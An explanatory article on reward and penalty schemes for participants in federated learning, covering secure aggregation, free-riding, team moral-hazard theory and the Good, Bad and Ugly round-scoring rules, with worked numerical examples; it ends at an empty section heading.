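# Reward and punishment rules for participants in federated learning rounds

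## What happens in a federated learning round and what the server can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. A central server sends the model to the data holders, they train it on their own machines, and the server combines what they send back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google, with phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A phone keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people really type, which includes passwords and private messages. Google has since used federated learning in its Android keyboard, Gboard, and Apple has used it for its own keyboard and for "Hey Siri". Hospitals and banks have tried it for jobs like diagnosis and fraud detection, where law or commercial caution stops them from pooling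 their records.

### One round, step by step

Training often takes hundreds or thousands of rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks a round into five steps. The server first selects participants from those available; a phone usually counts as available only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected participants download the current model and a training program. Each trains the model on its own data and computes an update, which is the change this training made to the model's parameters (the numbers, often millions, that determine how it behaves). The server then combines the updates into one aggregate, dropping stragglers once enough participants have reported. Finally, it applies the aggregate to the shared model, which becomes the starting point for the next round.

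The usual recipe for combining updates is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed and which Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, still count among the most popular methods in production. Each selected participant makes several passes over its data, nudging the parameters a little after every small batch of examples. The server then averages the resulting models, giving more weight to participants with more data. If participant n holds d_n examples and returns the model M_i^(n) in round i, the new shared model is

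M_i = Σ d_n M_i^(n) / Σ d_n,

where both sums run over the selected participants. As an invented example, suppose one participant with 100 examples returns a parameter value of 12 and another with 300 examples returns 8. The new value is (100 × 12 + 300 × 8) / 400 = 9. In the basic scheme the server takes each d_n from the participant's own report, so anyone who overstates their data gets more say in the model.

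Averaging separately trained neural networks can produce a poor model, as McMahan and colleagues found when they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters. When the two networks started from the same parameters, their average did better on the full training set than either one alone. A federated round always has a shared starting point because every participant downloads the same model. The method also suits phones, which upload slowly but can compute easily. Doing more training on the device between uploads cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with a method that takes a single step per round.

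The notation in what follows comes from Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, whose scoring rules appear later. There are N participants and I rounds. In round i the server selects a set S_i of b participants. After the round it measures the accuracy of the shared model, that is, the share of examples it gets right on a held-out test set that no participant trained on. The round improvement is the change:

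ω_i = Acc(M_i) − Acc(M_{i−1}).

If accuracy rises from 81.0% to 81.6%, ω_i is 0.6 percentage points; if it falls to 80.7%, ω_i is −0.3. Improvements tend to shrink as training goes on, regardless of who takes part. Measuring them also requires test data that resembles the participants' data. This is easy to arrange in an experiment, but harder when the data is on phones. Pejó and colleagues split their data into N + 1 parts and kept one for testing.

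### Phones and organisations

Researchers distinguish cross-device learning, where the participants are very large numbers of phones or other small devices, from cross-silo learning, where they are organisations. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, put the usual number of organisations at no more than a hundred. Most of the contrasts below come from Avent and colleagues.

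| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Phones, small connected devices | Hospitals, banks, companies |
| How many | A million to ten billion | 2 to 100 |
| Who joins a round | A sample of 50 to 5,000 | Usually everyone |
| Identity | No lasting identifier | Known by name |
| Repeat participation | Often one round per model | Every round |
| Dropouts | 5% or more of a round | Rare |

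A score that builds up over many rounds is only useful if the same participant keeps coming back. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese keyboard model that Google trained on phones over 38 days, in 3,000 rounds of 6,500 devices each. Of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed. That works out to about 2.3 rounds per contributing phone, which is very little evidence for judging any of them. Phones that were available more often, or at unpopular hours, were also more likely to be selected.

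In cross-silo learning, by contrast, organisations do return, but if all of them join every round, S_i never changes and a method based only on round results gives everyone the same score. Such methods need participants to return and the group to change between rounds. The experiments of Pejó and colleagues meet both conditions, because the server picks 2 of 5, 5 of 25 or 10 of 100 participants at random in each of 100 rounds. This setup falls somewhere between the two settings, and it is unclear how many real systems resemble it.

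### What secure aggregation hides

An update can reveal the data used to compute it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simple keyboard model in which some parameters change only if the user typed a particular word, so anyone who can read the update can tell which of those words the user typed. The paper describes secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server compute the sum of the updates without learning anything about any single update beyond what the sum reveals.

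The trick is to add noise that cancels. Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Take three participants with made-up updates: A has 3, B has 5 and C has 4. A and B agree on 7, A and C on −2, and B and C on 1. A uploads 3 + 7 − 2 = 8, B uploads 5 − 7 + 1 = −1, and C uploads 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. No upload reveals the update behind it, yet the three add up to 12, the true total. (The real protocol uses wrap-around arithmetic, which makes each upload look perfectly random.)

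Phones that drop out mid-round would leave unmatched noise in the total. Participants therefore first exchange encrypted fragments of their secrets, which the survivors can use to help the server remove that noise. The 2016 protocol tolerated the loss of up to a third of the participants and, for about a thousand users and a million parameters, increased the upload by a factor of 1.73. Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google had run a more efficient version with thousands of phones per round. *DisAgg* (2026) still treats the protection of individual updates as a central design requirement.

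None of this checks whether participants did any work. If C had skipped the training and put in 0, it would have uploaded 1, the total would have been 8, and the server could not have told which of the three had skipped the training.

The server still has the combined model and can run it on test data, so it also knows ω_i. It knows who took part because it must know who finished to remove the right noise. Pejó and colleagues showed that this information is enough to rank participants by the quality of their data, well above chance though far from perfectly. They regard this as a privacy leak and suggest fixes that include having everyone join every round and hiding participants' identities. Either fix would also disable any reward scheme that relies on the same information.

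Google's keyboard training no longer uses this design. In the system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, phones encrypt the training data itself and upload it once. Secure hardware in the data centre then does all the training, and it can decrypt the uploads only for programs that Google has published in advance. The operator cannot read the uploads, but it can still see which ones each round uses and still receives the resulting models, so it sees much the same as before. A phone can no longer skip the training, though it could still send bad data.

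### Why participants may not do as asked

Participants use their own computing power, bandwidth and electricity, collect and label data, and lose some privacy even with good protocols. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025) note in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* that the benefits tend to arrive late, are uncertain, and go to everyone. They distinguish obedient users, who follow the protocol regardless, from rational users, who follow it when doing so benefits them, and they consider it unrealistic to assume obedience in real distributed systems. A rational user may well free-ride, taking the shared model or the payment while contributing little.

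That verdict seems too harsh for phones. The keyboard's developer writes the training code, which runs overnight while the phone charges, and few owners will ever notice it, let alone tamper with it. The incentive problem is sharper among organisations, which control their own machines and may be rivals. *MarS-FL* (2021) gives the example of banks that jointly train a credit-scoring model. The larger banks, which have more and better data, may refuse to join for fear of helping smaller competitors take their customers. Rivals who do join have a reason to cheat. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and Konstantinov, 2023) models such a group as a game and finds that, for a natural class of actions, rational participants distort their updates so heavily that nobody learns anything. It also proposes mechanisms that give participants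 an incentive to be honest and bring learning back close to the level of full cooperation.

In practice, cross-silo projects rely mostly on contracts to govern participants. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects, and all of them described legal contracts between the partners, covering matters such as what data to expect, who may use the model and the penalties for violations. Partners tend to be similar in size, because those with the least data gain the most from a shared model and the others resent it. The researchers found only one real-world use of formal methods for scoring contributions, by academics working outside the partners' own network.

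### Reward rules, and the terms for judging them

A reward rule takes the server's record of rounds, (S_1, ω_1) to (S_I, ω_I), and gives each of the N participants a score, φ_1 to φ_N. A crude rule would give each participant the sum of ω_i over the rounds it joined. The three rules of Pejó and colleagues have the same form but assign points of +1 and −1.

Many published schemes instead pay participants according to their own reports of how much data they hold, how accurate their local model is or what the training cost them. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) objects that the best strategy is then to report favorable figures and skip the training. Much of the appeal of round results is that they are harder to fake.

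A score can determine a participant's payment, the quality of the model it gets to keep, its weight in the average, and whether it gets into later rounds. With secure aggregation, however, the server cannot reweight an individual hidden update and can only scale the whole sum. In *Trust-Based Incentive Mechanisms in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning Systems* (2026), a single trust score governs admission, suspension and rewards, and participants lose part of their deposit for repeated offences. Pejó and colleagues designed their rules to measure data quality and assumed that everyone follows the protocol. That assumption needs separate justification once money depends on the score.

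Game theory has four terms for judging a rule, and a shared kitchen illustrates all of them. Four flatmates are each supposed to clean once a month. Cleaning costs the cleaner £6 worth of effort, and each clean is worth £3 to every flatmate. If all four clean, each is £6 better off (four cleans at £3, less £6 of effort). But anyone who skips a turn saves £6 and loses only £3, so nobody cleans. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one can do better by changing only their own choice.

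Now the flatmates agree that whoever skips pays £6, split equally among the other three. Whatever the others do, a flatmate loses £3 by cleaning and £6 by skipping, so everyone cleans. The rule is incentive compatible because each person's best choice is to do what the rule's designers want. It is also budget balanced because the £6 is paid out in full as three payments of £2, and the landlord neither adds to it nor keeps any.

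A rule is individually rational if it leaves no one worse off than if they had stayed out. The kitchen rule can fail this test. Suppose one flatmate hardly cooks and values each clean at only £1. The threat of the fine still makes them clean, but they end the month £2 down and would rather give up the kitchen. Similarly, in the model of *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (2024), a firm leaves as soon as the joint training lowers its revenue. *MURIM* (2025) is a mechanism that aims to combine individual rationality, budget balance and truthful reporting.

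The kitchen rule depends on the flatmates knowing who cleaned. With secure aggregation, the server knows who took part in a round but sees only their combined update, like a landlord who knows which two flatmates were on this week's rota but sees only how clean the kitchen is. Based on that round alone, the server can only fine all of its participants or none of them.

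## Why participants free-ride on the shared model and on group pay

In federated learning, the shared model is just as useful to a participant that skipped the training as to one that did it, so each participant has a reason to leave the training to others. Payment that depends only on how the model turns out creates the same incentive, because it rewards participants equally whether or not they trained.

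### Free-riding, poisoning and poor data

Free-riding means taking the benefits while contributing little or nothing. Researchers had studied it at length in peer-to-peer networks before Lin, Du and Liu examined it in federated learning in *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (2019). They saw two motives. Some participants have no suitable data or do not want to expose what they have, and others have the data but want to save computing power. A later survey, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), still sorts free-riders by whether they control their own private data and computing power.

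A poisoner sends updates meant to degrade the shared model or change what it does, whereas a free-rider wants the model to turn out well, so as to use it or to receive the money that comes with a good one. This makes free-riders hard to catch with defences built for poisoners. As Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021) point out in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, those defences generally look for outlying updates, and a free-rider takes care not to disturb the training. Competition can make the distinction less clear. In the model of Dorner and colleagues, rivals join to get the shared model but distort their updates at one another's expense, which makes them closer to poisoners.

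A third kind of participant trains exactly as asked and still contributes little. For example, a hospital with badly labelled scans may do all the training and still make the shared model worse. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) explains that economists distinguish moral hazard, which concerns hidden actions such as skipping the work, from adverse selection, which concerns hidden facts about who the participant is. The difference matters for rewards because money can persuade a lazy participant to train, but it won't improve the records a hospital already holds unless it also pays someone to relabel them. However, a server that sees only the result of the round may be unable to tell which problem caused a poor result.

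Some cases fall in between. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulates a participant that copies a very small dataset until it is as large as everyone else's. This participant runs the training program and sends a genuine update, but a scheme based only on data quantity could not separate it from the others.

### What free-riders send

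The easiest method is to return the model unchanged, which Fraboni and colleagues call plain free-riding. Suppose four participants have equal weight and only three of them train. The average then moves three quarters as far as it would with the three honest participants alone. The next round starts from that average, and the honest participants keep moving it in the same direction. Under simplifying assumptions about the training process, Fraboni and colleagues proved that the gap between this model and the one the honest participants would have trained by themselves shrinks to zero on average over the rounds. The remaining random variation grows with the amount of data the free-riders claim to hold, so a free-rider who wants a good model has a reason to claim little data.

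That result is only partly reassuring, because the model still lacks whatever the free-rider's data would have added. If that data was unusual, the honest participants cannot make up for its absence.

A server that reads individual updates would notice an unchanged model at once, so the free-rider may add a little random noise, which Fraboni and colleagues call disguised free-riding. The free-rider can also recycle past updates by submitting the difference between the last two shared models, which is roughly the average of everyone's previous updates and looks much like a fresh one. Lin and colleagues tested such fakes on a standard set of handwritten digits with 100 participants, one of them a free-rider. One common anomaly detector failed to flag even carelessly chosen random numbers. A second detector caught the random numbers but could miss recycled updates, and it did better when it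 also used how widely the values in each update were spread. All these detectors need access to each participant's update, which secure aggregation prevents.

Secure aggregation does stop participants from copying each other's updates. In systems that use a blockchain instead of a central server, however, participants may publish their updates to one another. *When Federated Learning Meets Blockchain* (2020) describes "lazy" participants who copy a published update instead of training. It proposes that each participant hide a long pseudo-random signature in its own update and then look for that signature in everyone else's. In *Blockchain Assisted Decentralized Federated Learning (BLADE-FL)* (2021), lazy participants add noise to hide the copying, and the analysis bounds the damage based on the number of lazy participants and the amount of noise they add.

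Early work treated free-riding as a fixed trait. Lin and colleagues assumed that a free-rider fakes its updates in every round, reasoning that a participant without data never has anything to train on. But a participant that only wants to save effort could train honestly while it builds up trust and stop later. Later research, such as *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026), studies this changing behaviour.

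### Free-riding on the shared model

*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) gives a simple model of what participants gain and lose, which is needed to predict how much they will free-ride. Each participant, or agent, decides how much data to gather. All agents want the same trained model, all data points are equally useful, and each point costs agent i an amount c_i, which may represent labelling, driving a test car or a loss of privacy. An agent's utility is the accuracy of the trained model it receives minus the total cost of its data.

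For an agent working alone with m data points, they take the accuracy to be

a(m) = a_opt − 2√(k/m),

or zero where this would be negative. Here a_opt is the best accuracy that any amount of data could give, and k measures how hard the task is. The shape comes from standard theory about how well a model trained on m examples does on new ones. What matters is that each further point helps less than the one before.

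The agent should keep gathering until the next point adds less accuracy than it costs. The slope of a(m) is √k / m^(3/2), and setting it equal to c gives the best amount for a lone agent:

m* = k^(1/3) c^(−2/3).

With the invented values a_opt = 0.95, k = 1 and c = 0.001, a thousand data points would cost as much as perfect accuracy is worth, and m* is 100. The agent reaches an accuracy of 0.95 − 2/10 = 0.75 at a cost of 0.10, so its utility is 0.65.

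When ten such agents pool their data and each receives the model trained on all of it, they still collect 100 points in total, not 1,000. Each agent compares its own cost with the improvement in its own copy of the model, and once the pool holds 100 points, another point is not worth its cost of 0.001 to any of them. The agents may split the work evenly, at 10 points each, or one may collect all 100 while the other nine free-ride. In both cases, no agent gains by changing what it does.

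This is far too little for the group, because each new point improves all ten models. The efficient total is where ten times the slope equals the cost. That total is 10^(2/3), or about 4.64, times the amount a participant would choose alone, which gives 464 points and an accuracy of 0.857.

| Ten agents, each point costing 0.001 | Points gathered in total | Accuracy each agent gets | Combined utility |
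|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 1,000 | 0.750 | 6.50 |
| Shared model, each does what suits it | 100 | 0.750 | 7.40 |
| Shared model, efficient total | 464 | 0.857 | 8.11 |

Sharing makes the agents better off because they get the same accuracy for a tenth of the work, but it doesn't make the model better. In the efficient outcome, each agent would contribute about 46 points. An agent would then be tempted to drop out, because it would save 0.046 in costs and its model would lose only 0.005 in accuracy.

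When costs differ, free-riding is more extreme. If one agent has a cost of 0.001 per point and the others have a cost of 0.002, the others would each want only 63 points. They already get 100 from the first agent, so they gather none. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, in general, only the agent with the lowest cost contributes, and it contributes exactly what it would have gathered alone. They call this catastrophic free-riding. Their example is a law that makes self-driving car companies share data openly. The companies respond by collecting less, until each has about as much data to train on as before.

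Some tasks are too expensive for anyone to start alone. Accuracy in the formula stays at zero until 2√(k/m) falls below a_opt, so an agent needs more than 4k/a_opt² points to get anything at all, which is 4.4 in the example. Putting m* back into the utility gives a_opt − 3(kc)^(1/3), so the task pays only if c is below a_opt³/(27k), here about 0.032. (The paper's own worked example prints these limits as 4a_opt²/k and a_opt³/3k, which do not follow from its formula. The printed limit would allow a cost of 0.1, at which the agent's best plan would be to buy 4.6 points for 0.46 and reach an accuracy of 0.02.)

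Collaboration ought to be most valuable when the cost per data point is just above the limit at which an agent would start alone. At a cost of 0.04, no agent would start alone, but ten agents who gathered four points each would reach an accuracy of 0.63 at a cost of 0.16 apiece. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, self-interested agents will not do this, because the agent with the lowest cost would have to gather all the data and would rather gather none. Agents with exactly equal costs are an exception that they do not discuss. These agents could settle on splitting the eight or nine points that a lone agent would have gathered had it started, but this fails if every agent's cost is slightly different.

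Their remedy is to give each agent a model whose accuracy depends on how much data it supplied. This requires the server to have an accurate record of each agent's contribution, and the data must be trusted to be real. They note that their framework would otherwise need a way to verify the data.

### When participants' data differ

The prediction that one agent contributes all the data assumes that data points are interchangeable. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) tested this assumption on handwriting data in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*. They trained models on a fixed amount of data from two participants, and the larger the first participant's share, the better the model did on that participant's handwriting. Other people's data is therefore an imperfect substitute for a participant's own, which gives participants a reason to contribute that Karimireddy and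 colleagues leave out.

In the model of Procaccia and colleagues, each agent wants to keep the error on its own kind of data below a target with high probability while contributing as little as possible. Their example has two players, Alice and Bob, and two possible cases, A and B. To use invented numbers, suppose Alice's data shows case A 98% of the time and case B 2% of the time, Bob's shows the reverse, and both want to be 95% sure that the training set covers both cases. If each labels one example, they succeed with probability 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. If Bob labels nothing, Alice needs to label 149 examples to be 95% sure of finding case B in her own data.

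Two labels are enough if Alice and Bob each do a little, and that outcome is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for Alice to label 149 and Bob none, because Bob already has what he wants and Alice cannot safely label fewer. Free-riding can therefore greatly increase the group's total work without lowering the model's quality, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal it. Procaccia and colleagues also construct cases in which even the equilibrium with the smallest total contribution requires many times more than full cooperation, with no upper limit on the ratio. In other cases, no stable set of fixed contributions exists.

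*Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (Yi, Niu and Wei, 2025) reports a more optimistic result. Agents with data of similar quality join the training as a group, and under mild assumptions their own choices coincide with what is best for everyone. However, the agents can only choose between joining the shared training and training alone. The problem here is agents who join and then slack off, and the paper does not give them that option. I therefore think the result is about who joins, and it leaves open what they do afterwards.

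### Free-riding on group pay

Paying participants could discourage free-riding. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) defines an agent's utility as its accuracy, minus its costs, plus a payment that may depend on what everyone contributed. However, a server that uses secure aggregation can base payments only on the joint result.

Economists worked on this problem long before federated learning existed. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, asked how to pay a team when only its total output is visible. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes that fills in the proof, states the premises one by one:

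- There are at least two team members. Each chooses how much effort to make, and nobody else can see it.
- Output depends on everyone's effort and on nothing else, so luck plays no part. More effort always gives more output, but an extra unit of effort never adds more than the unit before it.
- Members care only about their pay and the cost of their own effort, and an extra pound is worth the same to them however much they already have.
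- The best outcome for the team, meaning the largest possible output minus everyone's effort costs, requires some effort from every member and leaves a surplus.
- Each member's pay depends only on total output. It may be negative, which amounts to a fine.
- Whatever the output is, the payments add up to exactly that output. This is budget balance.

Under these premises, no pay rule makes the best outcome an equilibrium. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team shares its output equally, each unit of effort produces £10, and e units of effort cost a member e²/2 pounds. The team does best when everyone contributes 10 units, the point at which another unit would cost as much as it produces. In a team of two, each member keeps only £5 of every £10 they produce and stops at 5 units. In a team of ten, each keeps £1 and stops at 1 unit. The ten then produce £100 instead of £1,000, and their surplus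 after effort costs is £95 instead of £500.

A cleverer pay formula does not stop free-riding if it must share out all of the team's output. If a ten-member team is at its best outcome and output drops by £1, any member could have caused the drop by working slightly less. At the best outcome, the effort that produces the last £1 of output also costs about £1, so whoever slacked off saved about £1. The rule cannot tell who was responsible, so to deter all ten members it has to cut everyone's pay by at least £1. These cuts total £10, but budget balance allows only £1, because the other £9 has to go to someone on the team.

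A team can prevent free-riding if it does not have to share out everything it produces. Suppose a team of two produces £200 when both members work hard, and that working hard costs each of them £50. Each receives £80 if output reaches £200 and nothing otherwise. If one member works hard, the other earns £30 by doing the same and cannot do better by slacking, because the team would then miss the target. An outsider keeps the remaining £40, or the whole output if the team falls short. Holmström saw this as a reason for firms to have owners who are separate from the workforce, because such owners can keep whatever the workers are not paid.

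Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that the outsider profits when the team fails and so has an interest in failure. Without an outsider, though, the members would cancel the agreement after a bad result and share the output. The scheme also permits a bad equilibrium in which neither partner works, because each expects the other to do nothing and reaching £200 alone would cost far more than £80.

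In federated learning, much depends on whether someone outside the group can pay. A phone company that trains a keyboard model is outside the group of phone owners, benefits from the model and can pay for it. *Slack and Budget Breaking in Threshold Team Production* (2026) avoids the budget-balance obstacle with the same kind of arrangement, a prize funded by someone outside the team who benefits from the finished job. Five hospitals that train a model for their own use have no such outsider, so they would have to appoint one and trust it with their fines.

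Later economists found other exceptions. Rasmusen showed that budget-balanced rules can work if members dislike risk strongly enough or have enough to lose. After a poor result, such a rule could fine everyone except one randomly chosen member, who receives all the money. A hospital seems unlikely to agree to that. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), its background paper for that year's economics prize, mentions work showing that balanced rules can often get close to full effort by having members deviate slightly, in ways that make a cheat easier to identify.

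The most useful exception for a server may be in *Joint Production in Teams*, which lets output have several dimensions. With ten members who each choose a single level of effort, two separate measures of output are generally enough for a balanced rule to achieve the best outcome. A server could get several measures by testing the shared model on several kinds of data. But the method assumes, as Holmström does, that effort determines output exactly, which isn't true of test accuracy.

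### A bonus for every successful round

The same participants with the same data can produce a better or worse round by chance, for instance because the training program shuffles the examples differently. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* observes that harsh group penalties stop working once luck affects the result, and that teams may then have to be smaller than would otherwise be ideal.

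Suppose the server pays every participant in a round a bonus R if the round improves the model, and nothing if it does not. Training costs a participant C. It is worth doing only if

R × (chance of improvement if I train − chance of improvement if I do not) ≥ C.

The participant's own training has to change the odds. A bonus that it would probably receive anyway is no reason to work.

As an invented example, suppose ten participants contribute equally, the expected improvement is 1 when everyone trains, and training noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If all ten train, the model improves with probability 0.841. If one shirks, the expected improvement drops to 0.9 and the probability to 0.816. This lowers everybody's chance of a bonus by only 2.5 percentage points, so the bonus R has to be about 39 times the cost of training to make training worthwhile. With two participants,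 one shirker halves the expected improvement and the probability drops to 0.691, so a bonus of about 7 times the cost is enough.

| Participants in the round | Chance of improvement, all train | Chance if one shirks | Bonus needed per £1 of training cost | Expected total payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.841 | 0.691 | £6.70 | £11 |
| 10 | 0.841 | 0.816 | £39.40 | £331 |
| 100 | 0.841 | 0.839 | £411 | £34,600 |

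With ten participants, the server pays an average of £331 for £10 worth of training. A tenfold increase in the number of participants raises the bill about a hundredfold, because there are ten times as many bonuses and each has to be ten times as large. The incentive depends only on the difference in pay between a good and a bad round, so the server could instead fine each participant £39.40 after a failed round. An honest participant would then pay an average of £6.25 a round in fines through bad luck alone, on top of the £1 for training. Unless the model was worth more than £7.25 a round to that participant, the rule would not be individually rational.

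A bonus too small to make everyone train can still persuade some participants, because the first to train raises the chance of improvement from 0.500 to 0.540, which is more than the tenth adds. At £30, six participants train and four ride free, and none of the ten would gain by switching. The server's operator would see 73% of rounds succeed and could easily mistake this for slightly disappointing work by all ten.

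Under this rule, a participant's own training matters less when others train more. *Nonlinear Equilibrium Transitions in a Potential Game Model for Federated Learning* (Liu, Wang and Zuazua, 2026) describes a design that reverses this by paying each participant for its own effort at a rate that rises with the group's average effort. If participants are identical, effort stays at the minimum as pay increases until the reward factor reaches a critical value, then jumps to the maximum. In the paper's training experiments, performance also improved most near the critical value. However, the scheme requires the server to measure how much each participant trained, which a server that pays on group results cannot do.

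Using small groups is by far the cheapest way to strengthen the incentive from a group bonus, but it weakens the privacy that secure aggregation is meant to provide. In a round with two participants, either one can subtract its own update from the combined update to get the other's.

### Reasons to train anyway

The figures above are for participants who care only about the bonus, but many also want the model. If each unit of improvement is worth £5 to every participant in the ten-person example, then a participant's own training makes the model worth £0.50 more to them. The bonus has to cover only the other £0.50 of the cost and falls to about £20. At £10 a unit, no bonus is necessary. Hospitals that badly need a diagnostic model may be in this position. Participants still compare the cost of training only with the improvement it makes to their own copy, the same comparison that led ten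 agents to stop at 100 data points. Later rounds also partly make up for a poor one, so a participant loses even less by skipping a single round than the example suggests.

On phones, default software is probably the better protection against free-riding, because few owners will ever change it. Payment could undermine this. An owner who would otherwise never tamper with a keyboard app might do so for £39 a round, and someone with a hundred cheap devices would have a reason to try.

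People cooperate more than the theory predicts. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which 30% to 70% of participants typically cooperate even when self-interest points the other way. These were individuals, often playing for small sums, so the figures are weak evidence of how rival banks would behave. Karimireddy and colleagues also cite research in which people became less willing to contribute merely because they believed others were free-riding.

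Reputation may be a stronger motive among organisations, which know each other by name and hope to be invited into the next project. In Holmström's model of careers, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes it, people work hard early on even for a fixed wage, because good results persuade future employers that they are able. Near the end of their careers they have nobody left to impress, and they stop making the effort. Members of a consortium might do the same in its last few rounds. Reputation also depends on results that others can trace to one participant. With secure aggregation, participants can build a reputation only from the results of whole rounds, which they share with everyone else who took part.

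## Three rules that score everyone in a round by the round's result

Everyone in a round shares its result, but a server can still learn about individuals if the groups keep changing. Pejó and colleagues gave an idealised example in an earlier version of their paper. Five participants, A to E, hold data of high, medium or low quality, and two of them train in each round. A round is good if it pairs high quality with high or medium, normal if it pairs high with low or medium with medium, and bad otherwise. Suppose BD is a good round, CD, AC and BE are normal, and CE and AE are bad. These results are possible only if B has high-quality data, E has low-quality data, and A, C and D have medium.

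In a real round, the server can measure only the change in accuracy. If that change were the sum of the participants' data qualities, the server could write one equation per round and solve for the qualities. With random variation in training, this would be a standard estimation problem. A harder problem is that improvements shrink as training goes on. Judging a round requires knowing how much improvement to expect at that stage, but that depends on the quality of everyone's data, which is what the server is trying to estimate. Pejó and colleagues therefore used three simple scoring rules, named after the 1966 western *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*.

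Pejó and colleagues devised the rules as an attack on privacy. Besides the server, any participant who receives the shared model after each round, has test data and knows who took part could compute the same scores. They then proposed using the scores to measure contributions, improve training and detect cheats. The paper first appeared in July 2020, and the journal version followed in *IEEE Transactions on Big Data* in October 2023.

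### The rules and the algorithm

As before, ω_i is the round improvement and S_i is the set of b participants in round i.

- The Good: if ω_i > ω_{i−1}, everyone in S_i gets +1.
- The Bad: if ω_i < ω_{i+1}, everyone in S_i gets −1.
- The Ugly: if ω_i < 0, everyone in S_i gets −1.

Because improvements normally shrink from round to round, a round that improves the model more than the previous one suggests good data. A round that improves it less than the next one suggests poor data, since the next round may be making up for gains it missed. The Good and the Bad are therefore relative rules. The Ugly is an absolute rule, based on the premise that when accuracy falls, someone in the round probably supplied poor data.

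The server begins with a random model and a score of zero for every participant. In each round it does the following:

1. It selects b participants at random, and they train the current model on their own data.
2. It averages their models and measures ω_i on the test set.
3. If there was an earlier round and ω_i > ω_{i−1}, it adds 1 to the score of everyone in S_i and subtracts 1 from the score of everyone in S_{i−1}.
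4. If ω_i < 0, it subtracts 1 from the score of everyone in S_i.

The Good and the Bad share a step because both apply when round i does better than round i−1. Leaving ties aside, the two rules together add a point to a participant's score if their round did better than both of its neighbours, subtract one if it did worse than both, and otherwise leave the score unchanged. The Ugly subtracts another point if accuracy fell, so one round can change a participant's score by anything from −2 to +1.

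Nobody can gain a point for the first round because there is no earlier round to compare it with. The Bad never applies to the last round because no round follows it. In the algorithm, the Ugly does not apply to a round that leaves accuracy unchanged, although Pejó and colleagues describe that rule as covering any round that does not improve the model.

### A worked example

In this invented example, accuracy changes by 30, 15, 7, −1, 7 and 2 percentage points over six rounds.

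| Round | Participants | Improvement | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | +30 | None |
| 2 | C, D | +15 | None |
| 3 | A, E | +7 | None |
| 4 | B, C | −1 | B and C −1 (Ugly) |
| 5 | D, E | +7 | D and E +1 (Good), B and C −1 (Bad) |
| 6 | A, C | +2 | None |

The final scores are A 0, B −2, C −2, D +1 and E +1.

Suppose only B has bad data. B correctly ranks last, but C ties with it because the two once trained in the same round. C's other rounds, with D and then with A, improved the model by 15 and 2 points, but C got no reward for them because each followed a round with a bigger gain. D and E got their reward for improving the model by 7 points right after a bad round, whereas A and E got nothing for the same improvement in round 3.

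More rounds could separate C's score from B's if the server kept pairing them with other people. But after six rounds, a server that paid by score would take as much from C as from B.

### What the scores add up to

The five scores in the example sum to −2, and the algorithm guarantees this. Step 3 gives one point each to b participants and takes one point each from b participants, so it never changes the total. Step 4 takes b points whenever accuracy falls. If K is the number of rounds that lowered accuracy, then

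φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_N = −b × K.

The example has two participants per round and one bad round, which gives −2. The average score is −bK/N, which can never be positive.

In their experiments, Pejó and colleagues saw this effect even for participants with perfect labels, whose scores were mostly negative and kept falling. Only the Ugly lowers the total, because the Good and the Bad always cancel out in it. The paper's explanation, that one rule raises scores and two lower them, is therefore not quite right.

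A score of −4 therefore means little by itself, and the server can use the scores only to compare participants. If points were money, the Good and the Bad would be budget balanced, since participants in one round would pay those in the next. Under the Ugly, participants would pay a fine that no participant receives, so someone outside the group would have to keep it.

The total is also unrelated to how much the group achieved. The model in the example gained 60 points of accuracy, but the scores would still sum to −2 if it had gained 20, as long as accuracy fell in just one round. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) lists properties that a fair contribution score should have. Two of them are that the scores add up to the whole value the group created and that a participant who adds nothing gets zero. The three rules guarantee neither, and the paper, which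 Pejó co-wrote, states that they lack built-in fairness properties.

### How well the scores ranked data quality

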